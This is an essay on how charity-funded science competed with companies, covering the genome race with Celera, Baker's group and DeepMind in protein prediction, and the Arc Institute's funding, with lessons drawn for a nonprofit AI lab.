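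The machines of the time could read only a few hundred bases at a stretch, so biologists used shotgun sequencing. They broke DNA into random overlapping fragments, read them, and had a computer reassemble them by matching the overlaps. This is difficult with human DNA because it contains many near-identical repeats, and a fragment from one repeat may seem to fit in thousands of places.

The public project dealt with repeats by dividing the genome first. Its scientists cut the DNA into pieces of about 170,000 bases, worked out where each piece belonged, and shotgun-sequenced the pieces one at a time. A misplaced fragment could then cause errors only within its own piece. The mapping took extra time but made up only around a tenth of the total cost.

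Since 1996 the project's laboratories had also followed the Bermuda rules, named after the island where their leaders met. The rules required them to put new sequence on a public website within 24 hours, where anyone could use it, including competitors. The Sanger Centre had a screen in its reception area that showed the bases as they came out of the laboratory.

### May 1998

The competitor was Craig Venter, a geneticist who had founded a research institute in Maryland. With the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer, he announced a company that would sequence the human genome in three years. BioWorld reported a $200 million investment and a plan to run 230 of Perkin-Elmer's new sequencing machines. The company would sell its data and patent some genes. It would skip the mapping stage and shotgun-sequence the whole genome at once.

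Wellcome responded the next day. It had agreed to pay for a sixth of the genome and now doubled that to a third, which brought its total commitment to £205 million. It said it was ready to challenge patents on raw DNA sequence in court and would discuss doing as much as half of the genome in Britain. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) said Venter planned to produce a partial sequence, delay its release and keep exclusive rights to some of it. A £110 million commitment takes more than a day to plan, so Wellcome's staff had presumably prepared much of it before they heard the news, but the timing and wording leave little doubt that the announcement was aimed at Venter.

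Wellcome risked a fairly small share of its budget. The extra £110 million came to about £16 million a year over seven years, while the Trust was spending about £300 million a year on research. But at 1999 exchange rates the total was about $180 million, nearly as much as Perkin-Elmer had promised for all of Celera.

In September 1998 the public project's leaders moved its finish date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough "working draft" by 2001. About six months later they brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000. To pay for this, Wellcome rearranged its funding so that the Sanger Centre could spend £48 million within twelve months, almost a quarter of the £205 million (Wellcome Sanger Institute, *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000*, 1999).

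The project's leaders said it was ahead of schedule because sequencing had become more efficient. Some researchers thought competition with Celera was a bigger factor, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. They were probably right, at least about the draft, because a project with no rival would have had less reason to publish a version full of gaps before finishing the full sequence.

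### Who paid for the public side?

Wellcome's money paid for about a third of the public effort's sequence, the largest share produced by any single laboratory. Most of the rest came from American laboratories funded by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of NIH, and the US Department of Energy. Groups in Japan, France, Germany and China contributed smaller amounts. In Britain, the government's Medical Research Council also helped to pay.

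A third is a better measure of Wellcome's part in the race than its share of the project's budget. Its £205 million was about $330 million, or 11% of the $3 billion total, but that total covered fifteen years and much besides human sequencing, such as genetic maps and work on other species.

In the decisive year, the two main public funders gave almost equal amounts. Wellcome's £48 million was worth about $78 million, and NHGRI gave $81.6 million to three American centres. Together they provided about $160 million for one year's work, while Perkin-Elmer initially planned to spend $200 million over three years. Celera may have spent much more than planned, but the public side had at least comparable resources and had started eight years earlier.

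### Two drafts on one day

By March 2000 the public database held more than two billion bases of human sequence, available "without fees, patents, licences or limitations" (Wellcome Sanger Institute, *Two-thirds of Human Genome Given to Researchers Worldwide*, 2000). On June 26 both sides appeared at the White House, where Celera announced its first assembly of the genome and the public project announced its rough draft.

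The draft was very rough. At a press conference at Wellcome's offices that morning, Jane Rogers of the Sanger Centre said that the project had covered 97% of the genome. But Walgate's *Public or private?* reports that it had sequenced only 87%, and that only 24% met its final standard of 99.99% accuracy. Filling the remaining gaps would take another two or three years.

The teams published their papers in the same week of February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. The two sides had agreed on the joint announcement and this timing after long talks about toning down their public quarrel. A tie suited both of them, but it concealed a disagreement about how much of Celera's genome was its own work.

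### Did Celera need the public data?

*The sequence of the human genome* (Venter, Adams and colleagues, 2001) combined two sets of data. Celera had made 27 million reads of its own from the DNA of five people, covering each base about five times on average (5.1-fold coverage). It also downloaded public sequence and cut it up by computer into artificial reads of 550 bases.

A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who led three of the largest public laboratories, attacked this in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002). They pointed out that Celera had never published an assembly made from its own reads alone. They also objected to how Celera had cut the public data into artificial reads, each overlapping the next by exactly half its length, so that the set covered every available stretch twice with no gaps.

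Real reads fall at random, and the difference is large. If *c* is the average coverage, the share of bases that random reads miss is about

*e*^(−*c*)

Randomly placed reads would miss 13.5% of a genome at twofold coverage and 0.6% at Celera's 5.1-fold coverage, which is still some 18 million bases of a human genome. Evenly spaced reads miss nothing at twofold coverage. Waterston and colleagues argued that a computer could simply join such reads back together, and that Celera's method had therefore preserved the public project's assembly while appearing to break it up.

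They tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished, and measured the reassembled stretches by N50, the length for which half of all the sequence lies in unbroken stretches at least that long. Evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage gave an N50 of 421,000 bases, compared with about 2,000 for random reads at the same coverage.

Celera's scientists replied within weeks in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (Myers, Sutton and colleagues, 2002), saying that the test was too easy. Chromosome 22 is only about 1% of the genome, so it contains far fewer repeats that could cause assembly errors. It was also a finished sequence, while most of the public data Celera had used consisted of short, unordered and sometimes faulty pieces. To cope with errors, Celera's software had to accept overlaps in which only 94% of the bases matched. When Myers and colleagues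 repeated the test with these complications, the assembled stretches became much shorter.

| Data that the computer had to reassemble | N50, in bases | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, random reads, twofold | about 2,000 | Waterston and colleagues |
| Chromosome 22, random reads, fivefold | 11,000 | Waterston and colleagues |
| Chromosome 22, evenly spaced reads, twofold | 421,000 | Waterston and colleagues |
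| The same, with exact overlaps | 2,488,500 | Myers and colleagues |
| The same, with 94% overlaps | 256,000 | Myers and colleagues |
| Chromosome 22 mixed with all the other public data, 94% overlaps | 20,400 | Myers and colleagues |
| All the public data, 94% overlaps | 6,800 | Myers and colleagues |

Myers and colleagues said that the long-range order in Celera's genome came from its own paired reads, taken from the two ends of longer fragments. Two reads known to lie 50,000 bases apart can link the stretches of sequence on either side of a gap. Half of Celera's published sequence was in linked groups more than 3.56 million bases long, while half of the public project's was in groups of less than 0.27 million.

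Both teams were defending their own work, and each seems to have been right about something different. Myers and colleagues accepted that neither of Celera's two assemblies relied purely on its own method. For one of them, Celera sorted the reads into 3,845 regions taken from the public project's map, and it used this version for all its biological findings. So Celera did not produce an independent genome in 2001. But the claim that Celera had in effect just put the public data back together holds up poorly under the more realistic test, and Celera's paired reads clearly added a lot.

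Celera's side eventually supplied the missing evidence. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail et al., 2004) described an assembly of Celera's own reads and checked it against the public project's nearly complete genome. *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004) reported that a critic from the public side was still unimpressed.

For a nonprofit AI lab, the quarrel over credit matters less than the one-way flow of data. Celera could download the public sequence every night, while the public project couldn't add Celera's to its own. Waterston and colleagues took this as proof of the value of openness, since the public data had helped even a rival to publish sooner. But it also put the public project at a disadvantage. An AI lab that releases its models, data and code will help its competitors in the same way, and it should expect them to be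 ahead partly because of its own work.

### What happened to the genes that Celera held

Celera stopped sequencing after its 2001 paper. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, Celera had the sequences of some genes that nobody else had sequenced.

Celera protected its data by contract. Academics could view the data and publish research based on it but couldn't pass it on, and anyone who wanted to use it commercially had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory. The customers knew that the same data would soon be free. Venter said that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia had signed up anyway because they "didn't want to wait for it."

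The economist Heidi Williams (2010) used this episode in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* to measure how such restrictions affect later research. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes, or about 6%, for up to two years. For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers linking it to a disease or other trait and recorded whether a diagnostic test used it by 2009.

In the simplest comparison, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers by 2009, while other genes that became available in the same year averaged 2.1. Laboratories used 3.0% of Celera's genes in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others.

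This could be misleading, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes first, such as the one for Huntington's disease. The genes left for Celera may have been less interesting to scientists to begin with, and scientists had indeed published less about them before 2001. Adjusting for those earlier papers shrank the gap to between 20% and 30% of the average gene's outcomes.

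Williams then compared each gene with itself, before and after it became free. In simplified form, the model was

*outcome* = *gene* + *year* + β × *Celera* + *error*

Here *gene* stands for everything about a gene that stays the same, such as its medical importance, and *year* for changes that affect all genes, such as research budgets. *Celera* is 1 while Celera alone has the gene and 0 afterwards, so β measures the effect of Celera's control. Under that control, a gene got 0.11 fewer papers a year, a drop of about 45% relative to the average. It was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have even a tentative link to a trait, likewise a drop of about 22%.

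A last comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was resequenced, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment on one extra year of restriction. Once both groups were free of Celera's restrictions, scientists published about them at similar rates. But they still knew less about the later group when the data ended, which is consistent with a permanent loss of about one year.

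All three comparisons suggest that Celera's control reduced later research, and the last two address the objection that Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with. Williams's estimate that this control prevented about 1,400 papers and 40 diagnostic tests is less certain, because it uses the simple comparison, which doesn't adjust for earlier papers. Some scientists may also have worked on a free gene instead of one of Celera's, in which case science as a whole lost less than these figures suggest.

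Williams cautions that the study measures the harm from Celera's restrictions given that Celera existed. It can't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because the company's arrival may have led to the whole genome being sequenced a year or two sooner. If it did, the benefit of sequencing thousands of genes earlier could easily outweigh the harm from restricting 1,682 of them.

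### Who won, and could a charity do it again?

The race to a first draft was close to a draw, and slightly artificial. The public project won the longer contest. It declared the genome complete in April 2003, two years after Celera had stopped, and later scientists built on its sequence. It also kept the human genome from becoming one company's property, which was what Wellcome had wanted most. The US patent office did not grant most of Celera's gene patent applications, and Celera became a maker of gene-based medical products.

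This was possible mainly because the human genome, with its roughly three billion bases, did not change between 1990 and 2003. Once the Sanger Centre had released a base, that part of the work was done, and Celera could never again charge much for it. At the frontier of AI, a lab that matches this year's best model will find a better one on sale next year. Celera's customers also paid millions for data they knew would be free within two years, which shows how much an early lead is worth. A free AI model that arrives two years late might do a great deal of good, but it wouldn't take many customers away from the leading companies.

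A fixed target also made the cost predictable. If a third of the genome cost Wellcome £205 million, all of it would have cost roughly £615 million at the same rate. That is about two years of Wellcome's research spending at the time, or 5% of its assets in 1999. Wellcome could probably have afforded the entire sequence by dropping many of its other grants. No one can make the same calculation for staying at the frontier of AI, because that work has no fixed end.

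The method was also known. Shotgun sequencing dated from around 1980, and by the end of 1998 the Sanger Centre and its American partner had completed the worm genome. Sequencing the human genome was then mostly a matter of scale, though its repeated sequences made the task harder. The work was also easy to divide, so laboratories on three continents could each take a part of the genome and post the results. Training a large AI model is much harder to split up this way because the computers have to exchange information constantly. The public laboratories could also buy sequencing machines from Perkin-Elmer, even while it was funding their rival.

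The allied governments' laboratories probably mattered more than their money. Wellcome might have been able to fund the other two-thirds itself, but it couldn't have hired and trained enough people in Hinxton to do the work by 2000, and the American centres already had them. Government money also kept the project going after 2001, when press attention had faded but scientists still had thousands of gaps to close. Finishing the genome had great scientific value but little commercial value, and charities and governments have an advantage over companies in that kind of work.

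LawZero has government allies too, but it lacks the other conditions. It would come closest to Wellcome's position if it didn't compete on general capability and instead chose a task with a definite end, such as building a particular safety tool or dataset that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

If the standard is sustained leading-edge work, the genome race counts as one success within one generation of technology. Since then the Sanger Institute has mostly avoided direct races with companies. It buys its sequencing machines from them and leads in using those machines at very large scale. Its scientists catalogue the mutations that drive cancers and help lead a project to sequence about 70,000 species of plants, animals and other complex life in Britain and Ireland.

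The Sanger Institute never became independent in the way Wellcome is. It belongs to Genome Research Limited, a Wellcome subsidiary whose board included three Wellcome appointees in September 2024. The institute still relies on Wellcome for most of its money, and it would have no endowment comparable to Wellcome's to live on if the governors lost interest in genomics.

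## Could charity-funded scientists keep up with DeepMind on proteins?

Predicting the shapes of proteins is a better comparison for frontier AI than the race between the Sanger Centre and Celera to sequence the human genome. It is AI research, and its methods keep improving, so a team that catches up can fall behind again two years later, whereas the genome stayed the same throughout the race. Since 2018 the strongest competitor has been DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For several years its main academic rival was David Baker's group at the University of Washington. Baker has been an HHMI investigator since 2000, and several other charities have helped to fund his group's work.

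Baker's group never came first in a contest that DeepMind entered. But it came close within months of DeepMind describing its method, and it led for a time on the related problem of designing proteins that don't exist in nature. A nonprofit AI lab would have to decide whether it aimed to come first, follow closely or lead on a related problem, because these goals differ greatly in difficulty. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, has kept its newest system to itself since February 2026, which provides a test of what happens when a company stops describing its methods.

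### The 2020 contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Structure prediction uses a computer to work out the shape from the order of the amino acids.

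Researchers have tested their methods against one another every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure tell the organisers, who send the sequence to the contestants before anyone publishes the structure. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results (CASP, *17th Community Wide Experiment*, 2026). Contestants can't train a model on structures that aren't public yet, which makes CASP more trustworthy than a test that a lab runs on its own system.

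One common measure is

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, according to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, and nobody had come near that level before.

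To rank the teams, the organisers convert each score into a z-score, its distance from the average of all teams in standard deviations (Blopig, 2020). They then add up the z-scores for the 92 proteins and parts of proteins in the contest. CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment* gives AlphaFold 2 a total of 244.0. Two entries from Baker's group, the best academic team, came second and third with 90.8 and 89.0.

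Those totals mean that AlphaFold 2 was on average 2.65 standard deviations better than the field, while Baker's better entry was 0.99 better. They don't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate. Baker's group had also improved a lot. Its 2020 system was more accurate than DeepMind's 2018 winner, so it was about one contest behind. DeepMind had meanwhile replaced its system with an entirely different one.

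Compute explains little of the gap. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about eleven days, a run that a well-funded university group could have paid for, although many experiments came before it. DeepMind also had a large team of engineers and scientists working full time on one system. Few academic groups can organise themselves that way, because their students and postdoctoral researchers need results of their own.

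DeepMind in turn relied on public science. It trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that academic laboratories had built up over half a century, mostly with funding from governments and charities.

### Who paid for Baker's group?

HHMI employs Baker on the same renewable terms as its other investigators, but his group has always had other sources of money too. He directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Coefficient Giving gave the institute about $11 million for work on protein design and a flu vaccine. In 2019 the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organiser TED, promised it $45 million. The Washington Research Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the US government, through NIH and the National Science Foundation, supported the group's work on structure prediction.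 Microsoft gave computing time.

Calling the group "charity-funded" is a simplification, because a public university housed it and public grants paid for part of the research. This mix of support gave it a kind of security that HHMI gets from its endowment, since no single donor could have ended the work by withdrawing.

The group's newest model shows the same pattern, with added help from the chip maker Nvidia and its chief executive. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) lists HHMI, the Gates Foundation, the Grantham Foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology and Schmidt Sciences among the funders. It also describes a grant of computing from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as critical. Baker called that grant "transformational", according to Stiffler (2026), in *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first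 AI model*, and Nvidia researchers helped build the model. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run AI models, so it has a commercial reason to support open ones. A nonprofit frontier lab might also get Nvidia's support, although the lab's competitors would be among Nvidia's largest customers.

### RoseTTAFold

In December 2020 DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 in a talk at the CASP conference, without releasing a paper or any code. Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher with Baker, and her colleagues used the ideas from the talk to build RoseTTAFold. Its three tracks represent the sequence of amino acids, the distances between pairs of them, and their positions in space. Each track repeatedly updates the other two, so a guess about the overall shape can correct an earlier guess about which amino acids touch.

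RoseTTAFold was much more accurate on the proteins from the 2020 contest than anything Baker's group had entered, but it didn't match AlphaFold 2. The comparison also slightly favored RoseTTAFold, because the test was no longer blind. Baek and her colleagues suggested limited hardware as one possible reason for the remaining gap, since it restricted the size of the models they could try.

After a search of sequence databases, RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card to predict the structure of a protein of up to 400 amino acids. DeepMind had reported using several processors for days on some contest entries, but the version of AlphaFold 2 it released also took only minutes for a protein of that size.

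Both papers appeared on July 15, 2021, and DeepMind also published its code. Baker's group had posted a draft a month earlier, which may have hurried DeepMind along, though DeepMind had already submitted its own paper in May. Baker's group had closed most of the gap with DeepMind in about seven months, working from a talk. Academics closed the rest after DeepMind published its method in full. In 2022 a team led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University used DeepMind's paper and code to train OpenFold, a copy that was as accurate as the original.

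By 2024, academics could win the CASP contest, but largely with DeepMind's model, AlphaFold. Most academic groups had improved on it instead of building their own system. Kryshtafovych (2025) reported in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that nearly all the successful methods in that year's contest contained some version of AlphaFold. In most categories, the best of them was only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found very little progress on single proteins since 2022.

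### Designing proteins instead of predicting them

Baker had worked for two decades on the reverse problem, which is to choose a shape and then find a chain of amino acids that folds into it. A chemist can use this to make a protein that sticks to a virus, for example, or breaks down a pesticide. In 2003 Baker's group made the first protein with a fold unknown in nature.

RFdiffusion, which the group published in 2023, works on the same principle as AI image generators. The researchers trained RoseTTAFold further to restore protein structures that they had scrambled. The resulting model turns pure noise, step by step, into a plausible new protein backbone. A second program proposes a sequence of amino acids for that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then predicts whether the sequence would fold into the intended shape, and only designs that pass this check go to the laboratory.

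The group tested designs against five target proteins, and about 19% bound to their target. Its older methods had succeeded around a hundred times less often, so researchers had to screen tens of thousands of designs for each target. No company had published anything better at the time. In 2024 Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for structure prediction.

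This lead owed a lot to the work Baker's group did to catch up on structure prediction after its defeat in 2020. RFdiffusion worked much worse when the group trained it without starting from RoseTTAFold. The group also used AlphaFold 2 to filter RFdiffusion's designs.

DeepMind entered protein design after Baker's group. In September 2024 it announced AlphaProteo, which it didn't release, and reported that the system's designs bound seven targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as the best designs from existing methods. Baker's group followed in October 2026 with RFD4-Proteina, an open model it built with Nvidia. UW Medicine reports that the model's success rates in computational tests were five to ten times higher than previous models', and that laboratory experiments gave supporting results. But its developers could hardly compare it with private systems that outsiders can't run. The group clearly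 led on design for one generation of the technology and may well have led for longer, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that it meets the standard of sustained leading-edge work.

### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

Drug designers need to know how a protein fits together with other molecules, as well as its shape. In October 2023, Baker's group published a preprint on RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a system that could predict this. Seven months later, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which was more accurate. On a standard set of drug-like molecules, it put about 76% in the right position, compared with 42% for RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

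This time DeepMind held back the code. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 with a detailed description of the method, but scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and excluded most drug-like molecules. Many researchers protested in an open letter that they couldn't check or extend the work. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November, but it required academics to apply for the trained model and forbade commercial use.

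By then others had started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from its published description. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, later released Protenix, and AlQuraishi's consortium released an early version of OpenFold3. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, such models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3. The paper was evidently thorough enough for others to do this without the code.

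But several of these teams worked for companies, so charities can claim only part of the credit. The strongest charity-funded work came from Biohub, the research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund. Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2 in May, along with a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Much of the expertise behind it also came from companies. The research began at Meta and continued at a start-up, EvolutionaryScale, whose team Biohub took over in 2025.

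### What Isomorphic keeps private

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. The company published a 27-page report of the system's scores but not the model, the code or a usable description of the method. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told *Nature* that the system was "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to explain how. AlQuraishi compared the advance to an AlphaFold 4 but said "we know nothing of the details".

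Outsiders can't test IsoDDE, but they can run open models on the benchmarks Isomorphic used. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) tested several at KAIST, a South Korean university, for *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*. They also built SoupFold, which combines the internal calculations of several models, including AlphaFold 3, into one prediction. ClinLabInt's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the company's own figures. The table shows the percentage of predictions counted as correct.

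| Test | AlphaFold 3, tested by Isomorphic | IsoDDE, tested by Isomorphic | AlphaFold 3, tested at KAIST | Best open model, tested at KAIST | Best SoupFold combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies and their targets (FoldBench) | 47.9 | 75.6 | 52.4 | 59.4 (OpenDDE) | 68.2 |
| Proteins and small molecules (FoldBench) | 64.9 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 (ESMFold2) | 67.7 |
| Small molecules least like the training data (Runs N' Poses) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 27.8 (ESMFold2) | 28.9 |

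AlphaFold 3's scores differ by about four to six points between the two sets of tests, so the researchers must have used somewhat different cases or settings. It is safer to compare each system's gain over AlphaFold 3 within the same test. On antibodies, IsoDDE gained 28 points and the best open model gained 7. On small molecules in FoldBench, the gains were 11 and 3. On the hardest small molecules, which matter most for finding new kinds of drugs, IsoDDE gained 27 points and the open models did not improve.

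Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) claim better results for their open model, OpenDDE. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, they say it reaches IsoDDE's level of accuracy. They reported 70.0% on the FoldBench antibodies, where KAIST measured 59.4%. Part of the difference may come from how many attempts each team allowed the model, since OpenDDE improves with more. By their own figures, OpenDDE is still somewhat less accurate than IsoDDE, and they don't claim that it matches IsoDDE on small molecules. OpenDDE also seems to come from a company, Aureka, not a charity.

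Its training cost is still encouraging for a charity. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours, which would cost a little over $800,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

Isomorphic's scores should also be treated with some caution. *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting how strongly drugs bind, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons because the company hasn't disclosed its training data, and a better score may simply reflect better data. Diego del Alamo of the drug maker Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz's second version, doubts that private data mattered much, because Corso's own team was still finding large improvements in public data. If Corso is right, the open models should close much of the gap in time, though they hadn't done so ten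 months after the announcement.

CASP, which held its latest conference in Rome at the end of November 2026, would be the natural place to settle this. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and for immune complexes such as antibodies, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team ran several existing predictors in parallel and selected the best result. This shows what public institutions can do with published tools, but not that they have caught up with IsoDDE, because it is unclear from the report whether Isomorphic took part.

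Isomorphic, meanwhile, raised $5 billion in November 2026, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). Together the two rounds equal nearly seven years of HHMI's spending. This total overstates the competition that an open model faces, because the company plans to use part of the new money for clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), which cost far more than training protein models. Even so, the company can afford any experiment it wants to run.

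### Would catching up have been possible without publication?

If DeepMind had published nothing after the 2020 contest, its competitors would still have had the Protein Data Bank, the techniques that AI researchers elsewhere were publishing, and the knowledge that the problem was solvable. That knowledge was very useful, because research groups and funders who had seen the score of 92.4 knew that a big investment in better models could succeed. A company that stayed out of the contest would also have kept competitors from learning that the problem was solvable.

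Academics have also surpassed DeepMind at least once with their own method. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that one team, kozakovvajda, succeeded on more than 60% of the antibody targets in 2024, significantly more than any other team, without using AlphaFold as its main tool. But AlphaFold was known to be weak in this area, so the result is better evidence that academics can find a neglected problem than that they can match a company at what it does best.

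The earlier recoveries were fast because outsiders knew something about DeepMind's methods. RoseTTAFold's designers knew which ideas had worked, and the developers who copied AlphaFold 3 had nearly a full recipe, so each effort took only months. With IsoDDE, outsiders have had only scores, and they have made almost no progress on the hardest small molecules. Ten months is a short time, and private data may be part of the reason, so this doesn't prove that they can't catch up. But without publication, Baker's group would probably have needed years to match AlphaFold 2, and by then DeepMind would have had something better.

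A nonprofit AI lab that plans to stay a few months behind the leading companies while spending far less depends on them to keep explaining their work. Isomorphic stopped explaining its work once its predictions became commercially valuable for drug development, so such a lab needs a plan for when the leading companies stop too.

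## How far can the Arc Institute go on pledges and project grants?

The Arc Institute is trying to build the leading AI models in biology before secretive companies do, and to publish them. It trains large models on DNA and on measurements of cells, but it has no endowment like HHMI's or Wellcome's to pay for them. When it opened in December 2021, a group of living donors had promised it more than $650 million. As its AI projects have grown, it has also sought grants for specific purposes.

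### An institute without grant applications

Arc has three founders: Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford; Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer then at Berkeley; and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe. They had worked together on Fast Grants, a programme that got money to researchers quickly in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. LittleSis, a wiki about influential people, lists the economist Tyler Cowen as the founder of Fast Grants and Collison as one of its donors. Arc tries to do away with grant applications, which Fast Grants had made quicker. Hsu told The Lancet (2022) that raising money can take up more than half of a scientist's time.

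Arc hires its main scientists, the Core Investigators, for renewable eight-year terms and pays their full salaries and laboratory costs. The terms are a year longer than HHMI's, and evidence from HHMI suggests that long, flexible funding helps. At the end of a term, Arc will ask investigators to name the most striking effect of their work, which need not be a published paper. The first terms won't end until about 2030, so nobody knows yet how strict Arc will be about renewals.

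By autumn 2025 Arc had nine Core Investigators and 14 laboratories, according to the Arc Institute (2025). Konermann originally planned to add two Core Investigators a year until Arc had 20 laboratories.

Besides its laboratories, Arc has five technology centres, where professional staff develop methods and run large experiments. Konermann told The Lancet that the centres would be "much more directed" than the laboratories. Arc's investigators choose their own questions, as HHMI's do, but the centres work on shared projects that the institute has chosen.

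Arc partners with Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. Its investigators may hold faculty posts there, and the universities' doctoral students can do their research at Arc. Arc also gives each of its Innovation Investigators, who stay in their university laboratories, $1 million over five years to spend as they like.

### What the donors have paid

The Arc Institute's $650 million was pledged rather than held as an endowment. Arc said in its launch statement that donors "will contribute" the money, and The Lancet called it pledges. If Arc had owned the full sum from the start, a 4% payout would have given it $26 million a year. In 2024 it spent more than three times that, which would require an endowment of about $2.1 billion at the same payout rate.

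ProPublica's *Arc Research Institute*, which uses Arc's legal name, gives figures from its tax filings.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.4 million | $6.5 million | $8.7 million |
| 2022 | $97.4 million | $32.8 million | $72.5 million |
| 2023 | $53.0 million | $64.2 million | $61.9 million |
| 2024 | $120.4 million | $82.8 million | $100.7 million |
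| Total | $286.2 million | $186.3 million | |

Another figure for 2024 is an operating budget of $71.5 million. Grantable's *Arc Research Institute* reports that Arc gave away $11.3 million that year. That amount is the difference between the two figures, so the lower one probably excludes Arc's grants to others.

The $100.7 million of net assets isn't an endowment either. Impala's *Arc Research Institute* shows that property and equipment made up 47% of Arc's total assets at the end of 2024, and investments less than 1%. Arc had $43.3 million in cash, enough for about six months at that year's rate of spending. A year earlier it had $4.7 million, enough for less than four weeks.

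Such low balances don't necessarily mean that Arc was in trouble, because donors who pay in instalments may prefer to keep their money invested until Arc needs it. But if all of them had withdrawn at the end of 2024, Arc would have had months to find new funders, while HHMI could operate on its assets for about 26 years.

Arc's balance sheet also suggests that at least some of the $650 million pledged was conditional, or was a statement of intent that a donor could drop. US accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to count a donor's unconditional promise as an asset. Arc's total assets were $184.4 million, nearly half of them property and equipment, so they can't have included all the money that donors still owed.

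If everything Arc had received by then came from the original pledges, about $364 million was still to come. Together with the cash, that would cover nearly five years of spending at the 2024 rate, until late 2029, but spending had risen every year. In October 2025 the physician-scientist John Pluvinage joined as a Core Investigator on an eight-year term, until 2033. Arc can honour that commitment only if it raises more money or cuts other spending.

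### Fourteen donors and three directors

The Arc Institute names fourteen founding donors, counting each couple or family as one. They include Collison and his brother John, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz with his wife Cari Tuna, and five people from the trading firm Jane Street. Having so many donors makes Arc less vulnerable if one dies or loses interest. But most made their fortunes in technology or finance, so a bad enough crash could hurt nearly all of them at once.

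The donors' shares may also be very unequal. Impala lists nine grants to Arc, with a median of $7 million and a maximum of $70.1 million. If the largest grant arrived before the end of 2024, one funder had supplied about a quarter of Arc's money by then.

None of Arc's three board members appears among its founding donors. Nat Friedman used to run the software site GitHub, Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, and Susan Li is Meta's chief financial officer. Arc paid each of them $36,000 in 2024. The filings for 2021 to 2023 list Friedman as the only director, so one person held the top legal position in Arc's first years, as Hughes did at HHMI.

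Konermann is Arc's executive director and, according to The Lancet, has the final say on funding decisions. She is married to Collison, a co-founder and donor who was to have no role in running the institute. Their marriage would still make it awkward for the three directors who supervise her to overrule or replace her.

### Money for the virtual cell

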